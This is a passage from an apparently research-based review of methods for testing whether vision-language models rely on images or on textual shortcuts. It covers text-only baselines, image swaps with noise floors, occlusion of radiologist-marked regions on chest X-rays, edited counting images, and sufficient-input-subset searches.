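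The paper also states that, for every model and benchmark, the score without images exceeded the points that the images added. Its own counts contradict this for Gemini-3-Pro, which scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On all three benchmarks, Gemini-3-Pro also scored lower than the older Gemini-2.5-Pro without images and higher with them, so a newer model does not necessarily rely more on the wording.

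At least one later model still scores high without images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, tested GPT-5.4 on 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks. It scored 73.3% with the full input, 61.6% without the images and 32.1% with only the answer options, where chance is about 22%. After subtracting chance, its score without images was about three quarters of its full-input score. Many medical questions describe the patient's symptoms at length, and a doctor could often make a good guess from that description too.

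### Telling the model that the image is missing

In the runs without images, Asadi and colleagues kept the usual prompts, which mentioned an image and told the model to choose exactly one answer. They repeated the test on GPT-5.1 after adding a sentence that said the image was gone and asked for a best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better under the original prompt in 23 subjects, better when told to guess in 5, and equally well in 2.

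They suggest that the model works in two modes and exploits hidden patterns in the questions only when given the original prompt. That is possible, but they compared the prompts on only one model, and the added sentence also asked for reasons. Whatever the cause, a researcher who tells a model to guess may underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's score without images on both benchmarks where the researchers tested this. One explanation is that the model's training data contained some of the published questions, though the experiment does not establish this.

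### Training a predictor on the questions alone

A model can answer without the image because it knows a lot about the world, or because the benchmark's questions and answers follow patterns it has learned. To look for such patterns, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with no image encoder, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the large vision-language models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

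The small model had the advantage of training on questions from the same source as the test. The result shows that ReXVQA's questions contain enough cues for a high score without any X-rays, but not that the larger models used those cues.

Many benchmarks have no training set, so Brown and colleagues train the predictor on the test set. They split the questions into five parts, train a language model on the text and correct answers of four parts, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this with each part as the test, so every question gets a score from a model that never trained on it. They then subtract the same model's score before this training, which removes most of what it already knew.

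The training raised the language model Qwen2-7B's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, another benchmark with template-generated questions. It barely changed the model's score on MMMU's academic questions (−0.7 points). Yet GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without images, probably by using general knowledge, which this method is designed to exclude.

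The method can also reveal cues that an ordinary run without images misses. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored near chance on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5%) and MMStar (24.2%), a benchmark whose designers had already removed questions that language models could answer without the image. Training then added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

Brown and colleagues also use a random forest, a predictor that combines many simple decision trees, because they can see which cues it relied on. When the question asked for an object's size, the predictor relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object. Dishwashers, for example, barely vary in size. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that included them, and a bookcase was the closer object in none of its 42.

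Vision-language models can learn such patterns without ever seeing the test set. The researchers trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions, which they generated from VSI-Bench's templates but based on other rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so text alone could account for most of the gain.

Because the predictor never receives an image, it cannot detect a cue inside the picture, such as the metal token on the hospital X-rays. A low score is also only a lower limit on how much can be predicted without the image, since a stronger predictor might find more.

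### Measuring a single wording cue

A score without images shows that the text contains cues but not which ones. Wang and colleagues tested individual cues by editing them out and keeping the image. In the six medical benchmarks, the correct option was the longest in 35.3% of questions, compared with about 22% expected by chance. Writers of exam questions often qualify the correct answer and leave the wrong ones short.

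The researchers had GPT-5.4 lengthen one or two wrong options in 306 questions so that the correct option was no longer the longest. They ran 17 model configurations 20 times on each version, and accuracy fell by 6.58 points on average. Removing words such as "always" and "only" that made wrong options easy to dismiss lowered accuracy by 3.50 points in 101 other questions. Removing phrases about location or source that marked out the correct option lowered it by 4.77 points in another 101. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell much less, by 1.8, 1.4 and 0.5 points respectively.

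Editing a wrong option can also make it more convincing for medical reasons. To check this, Wang and colleagues instead shortened only the correct option and showed the models just the options. The models then chose it 6.79 points less often. On 21 questions where the procedure had left the text unchanged, the difference was only 0.27 points. Medical experts reviewed 150 of the edited questions from all three groups and judged 142 fully valid, with minor concerns about the other eight.

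These results are stronger evidence of a shortcut than a high text-only score, because in the main comparison the models had the image and their answers still changed with the length of the options.

### Removing the questions that need no image

Asadi and colleagues remove every question that any of the models being compared answered correctly without the image. With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, this removed between 74% and 77% of the questions on each of the three benchmarks in the table.

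Much of that would happen by chance. If every question needed its image and the three models guessed independently at random, the filter would remove 58% of questions with four options and 49% of those with five. The order of the models changed on two benchmarks, which the researchers emphasise, but Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on both. After filtering, the models that swapped places differed by only about 5 questions on MMMU-Pro and 10 on MedXpertQA-MM.

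The filter also makes the remaining questions unusually hard, because it keeps only those the models got wrong when answering from the text alone. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA with images, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options.

Wang and colleagues built a set of 1,000 medical questions, also called MedQA-MM. They repaired or removed questions with known cues and selected for difficulty and dependence on the image. Text-only accuracy on this set was 5.21%, compared with 53.96% on the full collection for their panel of open models. Random guessing would give roughly 20%, so removing cues alone cannot explain a score this low. The selection must also have favoured questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer.

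The score with all inputs was only 26.59%, and it rose to 28.47% when the models received only the image and options. In a separate sample of 70 errors, medical experts blamed 29 mainly on faulty questions or data. A set of questions can therefore have a low text-only score and still be a poor test of vision.

Brown and colleagues used rules about predictable answers to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. They also removed the same share at random, a control that helps with this problem. After the rule-based removal, the LLaVA-Video model they had trained on similar questions fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it. The gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas random removal left it at 12.4 on average, so the widening came from the choice of questions and not from the smaller test. The gap barely changed for the models that had scored lowest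 without video.

### Labelling each item by its strongest path

Scores for a whole benchmark can hide large differences between its items. In *Unveiling Modality Bias*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to label individual items in two misinformation-detection datasets that pair images with text. Some items need both the image and the text, but others don't. For example, a claim that Adolf Hitler has come back to life is false whatever picture accompanies it.

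Their causal graph divides the image into its core entity and irrelevant content, and the text into its core words and an irrelevant fragment. Each of these four parts has a direct path to the answer, and the core entity and core words also have paths through a joint representation. The researchers calculate an effect for each of the six paths. They label an item as biased towards the image or the text if the largest effect is along a direct path, and as balanced if it is along a path through the joint representation.

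The score for a verdict is a sum of five outputs:

O = tanh(O_c) + tanh(O_e) + O_f + tanh(O_w) + tanh(O_r)

The subscripts stand for irrelevant image content (c), core entity (e), joint representation (f), core words (w) and irrelevant text (r). The function tanh keeps a value between −1 and 1. An image-only model supplies O_c and O_e, a text-only model supplies O_w and O_r, and a model with both inputs supplies O_f. With placeholder text as the reference input, the natural direct effect of the core words is tanh(O_w) − tanh(O_w*), and their total indirect effect is O_f − O_f*.

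Three people labelled 300 items from each collection, and the causal method agreed with them on 64.67% of items in one collection and 68.33% in the other. Labelling every item "balanced" would have matched their answers more often, because they gave that label to about 75% and 74% of the items.

A vote among the causal method and two other measures did better, at 79.33% and 83.33%. One of these measures compares predictions with and without each input, and the other combines attention weights with gradients. The labels also depend on the models used to produce them. On one collection, replacing a single detector could lower the causal method's agreement from 68.33% to 44.00%.

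Some of the disagreement may not be error, because people judged what evidence an item requires, while the effects measure what particular detectors responded to. A detector can rely on an item's text even when people judge that the item needs both parts.

### What the result says about the image

A model that answers correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one. Suppose one model reads the colour of bananas from a photograph and another relies only on the language prior. Both answer "yellow" when the photograph shows yellow bananas, and both may also answer "yellow" without it, so we can't tell them apart by removing the photograph.

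The models' scores for "yes" and "no" are more informative than their answers alone. On POPE, Lan and colleagues found that covering or replacing the object weakened the models' preference for "yes" over "no", often without changing the answer.

Accuracy can also set a lower limit on how many answers the image changes. GPT-5.1 scored 28 points higher on MMMU-Pro with images than without, so at least 28% of its answers changed from wrong to right. The total share of changed answers may be larger, because others may have changed from right to wrong.

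A fall in the score is also ambiguous, because it can come from losing the evidence or from how the model responds to a missing image. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an answer option to the POPE questions. Under heavy noise, Gemma-3-12B chose it 78% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B 81%, but with no image, both chose it 0% of the time. A black image is a different test from no image, because "no" is the correct answer to whether it shows a dog.

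Results also depend on how researchers score refusals and badly formatted replies. Brown and colleagues counted GPT-4o's refusals as wrong answers, which lowers its score without images even where it could have guessed correctly. On CV-Bench, many of Qwen2-7B's replies before training did not begin with an option letter, and the researchers gave these replies chance-level credit. If they had counted them as wrong, the apparent gain from training would have been about 18.4 points instead of 13.1, partly because the model had learned the answer format.

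None of these adjustments tells the two banana models apart. To do that, the researcher has to keep an image in the input and change what it shows, for instance by making the bananas green.

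## Swapping the image and hiding the evidence

One way to change what the image shows is to swap it for another real photograph. If a picture of green bananas replaces a picture of yellow ones, the right answer to "What colour are the bananas?" changes. The input is still an ordinary photograph, so the model isn't reacting to a missing image.

Some answers would change with any new photograph because the lighting or background is different. Researchers therefore also make a swap that should not matter, such as replacing one picture of yellow bananas with another. The share of answers that change under this swap is the noise floor. A swap to an image with a different correct answer must change a larger share of answers than the noise floor to count as evidence that the model uses the image.

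### An audit of eight systems on chest X-rays

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, ran both kinds of swap on eight open-weight systems. Five are vision-language models: the general-purpose Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B, and the medical MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B. Two text-only controls, MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B, received only the question. The eighth, RAD-DINO, is an image encoder with a simple classifier on top for each finding, and it received only the X-ray.

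Of the 2,548 yes-or-no questions, 1,852 ask whether a finding such as pneumonia is present. In 452 of these, the finding is present and a radiologist has drawn a box around the evidence. In the other 1,400, the finding is present in 650 and absent in 750. The remaining 696 questions ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray accurately, and most of those sentences contain a planted error.

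The researchers kept the wording of each question fixed and varied the image. Besides the original X-ray, they used two swaps, three versions with a black rectangle over part of the X-ray, and three replacements: no image, random noise and a photograph of a cat.

When shown the noise or the cat instead of the X-ray, Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5 either answered "no" to each question about a finding or did not answer it. They kept between 25.1% and 41.3% of their correct answers, all on questions where "no" was correct. We can therefore learn little from these figures about how the models had used the X-rays.

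### Comparing the two swaps

The same-label swap substitutes another patient's X-ray with the same label for the finding in question, and the opposite-label swap substitutes one with the opposite label. The labels come from software that reads the radiologists' written reports. Lotfinia and colleagues then calculate three measures on the questions that a system answered correctly with the original X-ray:

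- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of correct answers that stay the same under the same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage of correct answers that change under the opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is the difference between the two rates of change: SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR).

The term 100 − UAR is the noise floor. Qwen has an OFR of 48.4% and a UAR of 74.3%, so its noise floor is 25.7% and its SSP is 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7 points.

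| System | Changed, opposite label | Changed, same label | SSP (points) | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 | uses image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 | uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 | uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 | uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 | unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 | ignores image |

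Gemma's SSP differs slightly from the subtraction because it covers only questions Gemma answered under both swaps. The text-only controls score 0 by construction.

A system "uses the image" if the 95% confidence interval of its SSP lies above zero. It "ignores the image" if no correct answer changes under either swap, and any other system is "unstable". The researchers fixed this rule before they ran the opposite-label swap. Mistral is unstable. Its interval runs from −1.0 to 3.9, so its answers changed about as often under the same-label swap as under the opposite-label swap. The opposite-label swap alone would have suggested that 15% of its correct answers depended on the finding. LLaVA-Med ignores the image, since it answered "yes" to every question. Each of the eight systems stayed in the same category on 1,380 questions about X-rays from a second hospital.

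Qwen's noise floor of 25.7% must come from differences between the X-rays rather than randomness in the model. The question set happens to repeat 88 combinations of X-ray and finding, and Qwen answered each one the same way every time. Some of the changed answers are probably ordinary mistakes about the finding, since another patient's pneumonia may be fainter and harder to detect.

The SSP can also be read as a measure of accuracy. An answer is correct for the new X-ray if it stays the same under the same-label swap or changes under the opposite-label swap. Qwen therefore answered correctly for 74.3% of the same-label replacements and 48.4% of the opposite-label ones, an average of 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. "Uses the image" is a low bar because it only means that the answers follow the label more often than chance. Qwen still kept about half of its correct answers when the label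 was reversed.

### Replacement images that differ in more than the label

Two patients' X-rays differ in many ways besides one finding. One may show a pacemaker or a second disease, or be taken from a different position. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, which takes the picture from the front, so the view hints at illness. A model could use such hints to match its answer to the label without detecting the finding.

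Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacements only on the label, but they also checked the 680 questions where both replacements happened to share the original's view. Every system stayed in its category on these questions, but among the systems that use the image, the SSP ranged from 16.1 to 33.5 points, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 on the full set. The view may account for part of the drop, though these questions could differ from the rest in other ways.

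A researcher can control for differences between patients by swapping in another X-ray from the same patient. *ModaLens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026) did this for nearly all of 3,199 X-rays and put 14 questions about each to MedGemma-27B, with and without the radiologist's report in the prompt. Swapping the X-ray changed 20.94% of answers without the report, but only 4.26% with it.

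Even that 4% is weak evidence that the model used the image when it had the report. Under a slightly different prompt, swapping the image changed the answer in 4.30% of cases where the finding's label changed and 4.81% where it did not, so the changes were no more frequent than the noise floor. The swap did move the model's scores a little. When the label changed, the score for "yes" relative to "no" shifted towards the new label in 57.9% of cases with the report and 65.4% without. The labels come from reports, so these figures measure agreement with what a radiologist wrote rather than with what the X-ray shows.

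Researchers can also replace the image with a similar one. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) includes such replacements, retrieved with CLIP, a model that can measure how similar two images are. A close match leaves fewer other explanations if the answer changes, but if the answer stays the same, the encoder may just have failed to capture a small difference.

### Hiding the region that a radiologist marked

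A swap shows that an answer depends on something that goes with the label, but not where in the image it is. For the 452 X-rays with a radiologist's box, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the box and counted how many correct answers changed. They call this percentage the causal grounding rate (CGR). They also blacked out a rectangle of equal size elsewhere, and call the percentage of correct answers that survived the irrelevant-mask stability (IS). The grounding specificity premium (GSP) subtracts the effect of the irrelevant rectangle:

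GSP = CGR − (100 − IS)

The irrelevant rectangle was either in the corner farthest from the box or in a matched position, usually the box's mirror image on the other side of the chest.

| System | Changed, marked region hidden | Changed, corner hidden | Changed, matched region hidden | GSP, matched (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 19.8 |
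| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% | 4.0 |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 3.5 |

In all four systems, hiding the marked region changed more answers than hiding an equal region elsewhere, but the difference was small for Qwen. The mirrored rectangle and the corner are both imperfect comparisons. If a disease affects both lungs, the mirrored rectangle hides real evidence, which makes the noise floor too high. A corner usually contains little of the lungs, so the noise floor it gives is probably too low.

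RAD-DINO followed the labels best under the swaps but hardly responded to the black boxes. It may have used evidence outside the box, or other features that accompany the disease. The boxes could also miss part or all of the finding itself. In 176 of the 452 cases, radiologists had marked the finding in two or more places and the box hid only one. When two radiologists reviewed a sample of 120 boxes, one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did. Boxes for edema, or fluid in the lungs, almost never covered the main location, yet MedGemma-1.5's rate of changed answers was highest for edema, at 69.7%.

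Two radiologists took the same test on 100 of these X-rays. Hiding the marked region changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. The three vision-language models that use the image fell between the two, at 20.5% to 27.7%. The researchers had asked the radiologists to judge from the rest of the image when a rectangle covered the region they needed, and the radiologists often could. So a model that keeps its answer when the region is hidden is not necessarily using a shortcut.

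A doctor could not tell from a model's confidence whether its answer depended on the marked region. Qwen assigned an average probability of 82.3% to correct answers that changed when the region was hidden and 93.5% to those that did not. Gemma's averages were 97.9% and 99.7%. Part of the gap is expected, because an answer with a probability of 60% is easier to change than one with 99%.

### Black rectangles as unusual inputs

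X-rays rarely contain black rectangles, so a model may respond to the rectangle itself. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give an example from brain scans in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. An image classifier correctly predicted "tumor" on a full scan, but its prediction changed to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. Across many scans, black patches pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when the researchers avoided covering the central area where tumours were most likely to be.

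Subtracting the effect of an irrelevant rectangle, as the GSP does, removes some of this distortion, but it removes all of it only if a rectangle has the same side effect wherever it is placed. Researchers can also fill the hidden area with realistic content from an image generator, or train the model on images with missing parts. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) left out the tokens for hidden patches instead of painting the patches black, which substantially reduced the distortion in image classifiers.

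Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and apply a small linear correction to its output scores, fitted so that predictions on partly hidden images match those on the full images. The correction takes little compute and reduced the distortion across several medical datasets. It would need care in an occlusion test, because it could also cancel part of the real effect of hiding the evidence.

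### Accuracy and image use compared

The text-only control, MedGemma-27B-text, scored 55.3% on the whole question set, higher than LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%), which both received the X-rays. On the 452 questions where every finding is present, it scored 91.8% and beat Gemma by 4.5 points on the questions that both answered. It did well there because it answered "yes" to 92.6% of all questions about findings. On the 1,400 questions with a mix of present and absent findings, it scored 46.4%, lower than the 53.6% it would have scored by answering "no" every time.

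Balanced accuracy corrects for this habit. It averages a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "no", so any constant answer scores 50%. On the 1,976 questions that require the image, Gemma scored 63.4%, Qwen 61.0%, MedGemma-1.5 57.4%, the control 53.0%, LLaVA-Med 50.0% and Mistral 48.9%. RAD-DINO scored 66.0% on the 1,400 of these that it could answer. Using the image therefore helped, but the best vision-language model was only 10.4 points ahead of the control on the questions they shared.

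Two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0% on a balanced set of 200 cases, and the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists had an advantage because they saw images 512 pixels wide, while the systems received images 224 pixels wide. On another set of 80 cases, all with the finding present, three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%. LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "yes" every time.

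### Which answers to count

The swap measures cover only answers that were originally correct, because good use of the image produces the opposite pattern when the original answer was wrong. Suppose a model wrongly answers "no" for an X-ray that shows pneumonia. If the replacement X-ray also shows pneumonia, the model should change its answer, and if the replacement is clear, it should keep "no". When all answers are counted, the systems that use the image changed between 38.1% and 45.1% of them under the opposite-label swap and between 26.1% and 31.4% under the same-label swap, a narrower gap than among correct answers alone.

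The drawback is that each system is scored on its own set of questions. Mistral answered "yes" so rarely that only 25 of the 452 cases with boxes counted towards its occlusion results. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also compared the four image-using systems on the 290 cases that all four had answered correctly, and the order of the systems' grounding rates stayed the same.

Scoring every answer against the new X-ray's label would include the wrong answers, but it brings back the problem of default answers. By this measure, Mistral scored 59.6% under the opposite-label swap, close to the 59.9% of the weakest image-using system. After that swap, 1,102 of the 1,852 X-rays lack the finding, so a model that always answers "no" would score 59.5%.

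The results also depend on how refusals are counted. When the image was a cat, Gemma often replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". Lotfinia and colleagues exclude such replies from every rate. The text-only control asked for the image in response to 251 of the 696 questions about report sentences, and counting all its non-answers as wrong would lower its overall score from 55.3% to 49.8%. If a correct answer that turns into a non-answer counts as changed, Gemma's grounding rate rises from 29.8% to 33.2%. Counting this way also raises LLaVA-Med's rates of change under the two swaps from 0% to 1.5% and 1.3%, so it would no longer meet the strict rule for ignoring the image.

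The software that extracts answers can also make mistakes. With a shorter prompt, LLaVA-Med mostly returned nothing, and the few answers recorded as "no" came from sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number".

### Editing one detail so that the right answer changes

Editing an image instead of swapping it for another can avoid most of the differences between two patients or two photographs. *Towards Causal VQA* (2019) erases one of the objects that a question asks the model to count, so the right answer falls by one. It also makes edits that should leave the answer unchanged, which serve the same purpose as the same-label swap.

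For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 554 pairs of pictures that differ in the number of one familiar part. For example, a rabbit might have two ears in one picture and four in the other. They checked every pair by hand and tested 16 vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with optional reasoning switched off.

| | Usual number of parts | Edited number |
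|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | not given separately | 64.6% |

Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the ordinary pictures but was well behind Gemma-4-31B on the edited ones. In 77% of their errors on the edited pictures, the models gave the usual number, such as two ears for a rabbit. Miscounting alone would have spread the errors over other numbers. It does explain some of the errors, since accuracy on the edited pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. The models also gave the usual number much more often when the edit had removed a part (64% to 67% of answers) than when it had added one (22% to 36%).

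Letting four of the models reason before answering raised their accuracy on the edited pictures by only 3.8 points on average. Warning all 16 models that some images were altered raised their accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, found a similar drop with a wider range of edits, including changes to logos and brain scans. GPT-5 fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the edited images, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 70.7% to 46.6%. Their prompts deliberately reminded the model of the usual answer, so these figures measure how well models resist that answer after a reminder. Models may do better without one.

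Editing a picture can introduce another difference, because the image generator may leave traces that a model responds to. *CounterCount* reduces this risk by generating both pictures in each pair with the same system. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) starts from existing images and has the generator redraw the originals too, leaving the detail that determines the answer unchanged. The generator failed to produce many of the unusual images, possibly because it is itself biased towards familiar shapes and colours. People therefore have to check the results, since a model that counts correctly will be marked wrong if a supposedly five-legged dog comes out with four legs.

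The prior in these experiments can come from the image as well as the question. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name with a more general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", accuracy barely changed, and neither did how often the models gave the usual answer. The models could recognise a parrot from the picture alone and give a parrot's usual number of legs, a shortcut that a text-only control would not detect.

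The researchers blurred everything except the parts to be counted, to make the subject harder to recognize. Average accuracy on the edited pictures rose by 4.3 points. The blur could not hide the subject completely, because an unblurred leg or feather is often enough to identify a bird.

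## Finding the fragments that are enough for an answer

If one unblurred leg is enough to identify a bird, researchers can remove most of the picture without changing the answer. They can search for such fragments automatically by removing parts of the input until removing more would change the answer. Unlike the tests that blacked out the area a radiologist had boxed, this search doesn't require anyone to mark the important part in advance.

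### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, ran this search on words. They define a word's importance as the fall in the probability of the model's answer when that word is missing:

importance of word i = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text without word i)

Input reduction repeatedly deletes the least important word, runs the model on what is left and recalculates the importance of the remaining words. It stops just before the answer would change. The researchers estimated importance from gradients to save time, and followed up to five orders of deletion at once to find the shortest fragments.

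In one task, the model had to answer a question by selecting words from a paragraph. According to one paragraph, Nikola Tesla had spent John Jacob Astor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the model still selected "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

The researchers also shortened the questions in visual question answering, leaving the images unchanged. When "What color is the flower?" became "flower?", the model still answered "yellow", and its confidence fell from 0.827 to 0.819. In both tasks, the shortened text averaged 2.3 words. On 200 visual questions that the model had answered correctly, people scored 76.1% with the full question and 40.6% with the shortened one.

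The flower example does not show that the model ignored the image, because the model still received the image. The model may have learned that questions about flowers usually ask about colour, which is a mild shortcut.

In a more worrying example, a paragraph said that the Panthers had practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. The question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and input reduction deleted "Broncos" first. Nobody could then have told which team the question was about, but the model still chose Stanford with the same confidence.

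Feng and colleagues attribute the short remnants to overconfidence, since nothing in ordinary training teaches a model to be unsure about a meaningless question. When they trained the models further to be uncertain about the remnants, the average remnant in the paragraph task grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, from 77.4% to 78.0%, so the models didn't need to be confident about the shortest remnants to answer full questions as well as they did.

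### Sufficient input subsets

A sufficient input subset is a small set of pixels or words that keeps the model's confidence above a chosen threshold when everything else is masked. If x_S is the input with only the set S visible, and τ is the threshold, the condition is:

P(answer | x_S) ≥ τ

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for such subsets in image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories. Their search first masks pixels one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose loss lowers confidence least, until the whole image is masked. It then restores the pixels in reverse order until confidence reaches the threshold.

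A 299-by-299 image has 89,401 pixels, so the first stage would need about 4 billion runs of the network. The researchers' faster version, Batched Gradient SIS, uses one gradient to estimate the effect of masking each pixel, then masks 100 pixels at a time, so it needs about 900 gradient calculations. The resulting subset may be larger than necessary, but the network's confidence in it is above the threshold.

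On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, the networks needed on average less than 5% of the pixels, or about 50, to reach 99% confidence. Four people who saw the 5% of pixels selected by the search identified the category 19.2% of the time, compared with roughly 94% for people who see full pictures.

On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the network Inception v3 needed 9.1% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. These pixels tended to lie near the border. For a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and the table, and for a giant panda they included bamboo. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, where a model assigns a category with high confidence based on a part of the image that means nothing to people.

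The location of the selected pixels depends partly on the search method. With one CIFAR-10 network, they clustered along the bottom edge because the search broke ties between equally unimportant pixels in a fixed order. When the researchers broke ties at random, the selected pixels were closer to the centre. The gradient version of the search, which they used on ImageNet, also tended to select pixels near the edges on CIFAR-10. The border pixels are enough for a confident answer, but the network does not necessarily rely on them more than on the rest of the photograph.

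### Are the fragments too unlike ordinary inputs?

A picture with 95% of its pixels missing is very different from anything in the training data, so the network's confidence may reflect only how it responds to strange inputs. Black patches caused the same problem in the brain scans that Sridhar and colleagues studied. Leaving out the tokens for hidden patches would help, but *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) explains that older image classifiers process a picture as one continuous grid and have no tokens to omit.

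Carter and colleagues instead trained new networks on the reduced images, so that such images were no longer unusual. They then evaluated these networks on test images reduced in the same way. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three types of network, where guessing scores 10%.

| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
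| Full | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Full | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |
| Selected 5% | Full | 21.0% | 20.9% | 41.6% |

The networks trained on selected pixels did almost as well as those trained on full images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns that carry over from the training images to the test images.

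This reply is weaker than it looks, because the choice of pixels can itself reveal the answer. The first network had access to the whole image, and the search kept the pixels that best supported that network's answer, so a second network could learn to infer the answer from which pixels remained.

The scores fit this explanation. ResNet20 scored 92.5% with full images but 94.9% after training on only the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 had selected, which is about ResNet18's own score. ResNet18 dropped from 95.2% to 92.5% when it trained on ResNet20's selection. ResNet18's selection probably helped ResNet20, since it did better with those pixels than with the full images.

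Random pixels don't leak information this way, yet networks trained on them still scored 50% to 54%. So a sparse set of pixels does carry real information, such as the blue of the sky behind an aeroplane. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 71.4% when trained on a selected 10% of the pixels and 64.5% when trained on a random 10%. The researchers did not train a network on border pixels alone, so these results don't show how much the border contributed.

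Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, report a similar result for text. The language model BERT kept more than 90% of its performance on tasks such as finding code from a written description, even when it was trained with 80% of the text masked.

Retraining also produces a new network, so it can't show what the original network did with full images. A simpler check is to test one network's fragments on another. One ResNet18 classified 94.8% of its own selected fragments correctly, but a second ResNet18, identical except for its random starting values, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. Many of the fragments therefore seem to work because of peculiarities of a single network.

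### Sufficient, necessary and used

The phrase "the model relies on this fragment" can mean at least three things:

- The fragment is sufficient if the answer stays the same when everything else is masked.
- The fragment is necessary if the answer changes when only the fragment is masked.
- The model used the fragment if it contributed to the answer that the model gave for the full input.

In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) used a search method to find sufficient sets of pixels, which averaged about 4% of the image across three classifiers. Sets that were also necessary and reproduced the original confidence averaged about 53%.

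They also found that a classifier which labelled a whole photograph of a ladybird "ladybug" gave the same answer when shown only a small set of its pixels. When they restored at most 20 more pixels, the answer changed to a kind of newt. A fragment that is enough for an answer may therefore stop being enough when slightly more of the picture is visible.

Redundant cues show why none of the three claims can replace another. Suppose a photograph shows both snow and people in coats, and the question is "Is it cold outside?" An imaginary model gives "yes" a score of 0.9 if there is snow, with or without coats, 0.8 if there are coats but no snow, and 0.1 if there is neither. It answers "yes" when the score is above 0.5.

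| Visible in the photograph | Score of "yes" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Snow and coats | 0.9 | yes |
| Snow only | 0.9 | yes |
| Coats only | 0.8 | yes |
| Neither | 0.1 | no |

The snow and the coats are each sufficient for the answer, so neither is necessary, but the model used only the snow when given the full photograph. A researcher who masks one cue at a time and records only changed answers would conclude that neither cue matters. Input reduction would remove the coats and keep the snow, which happens to be right here. But if the coats also gave a score of 0.9, the choice of which cue to keep would be arbitrary. Masking could not then show which cue the model had used, and the researcher would have to examine the model's internals.

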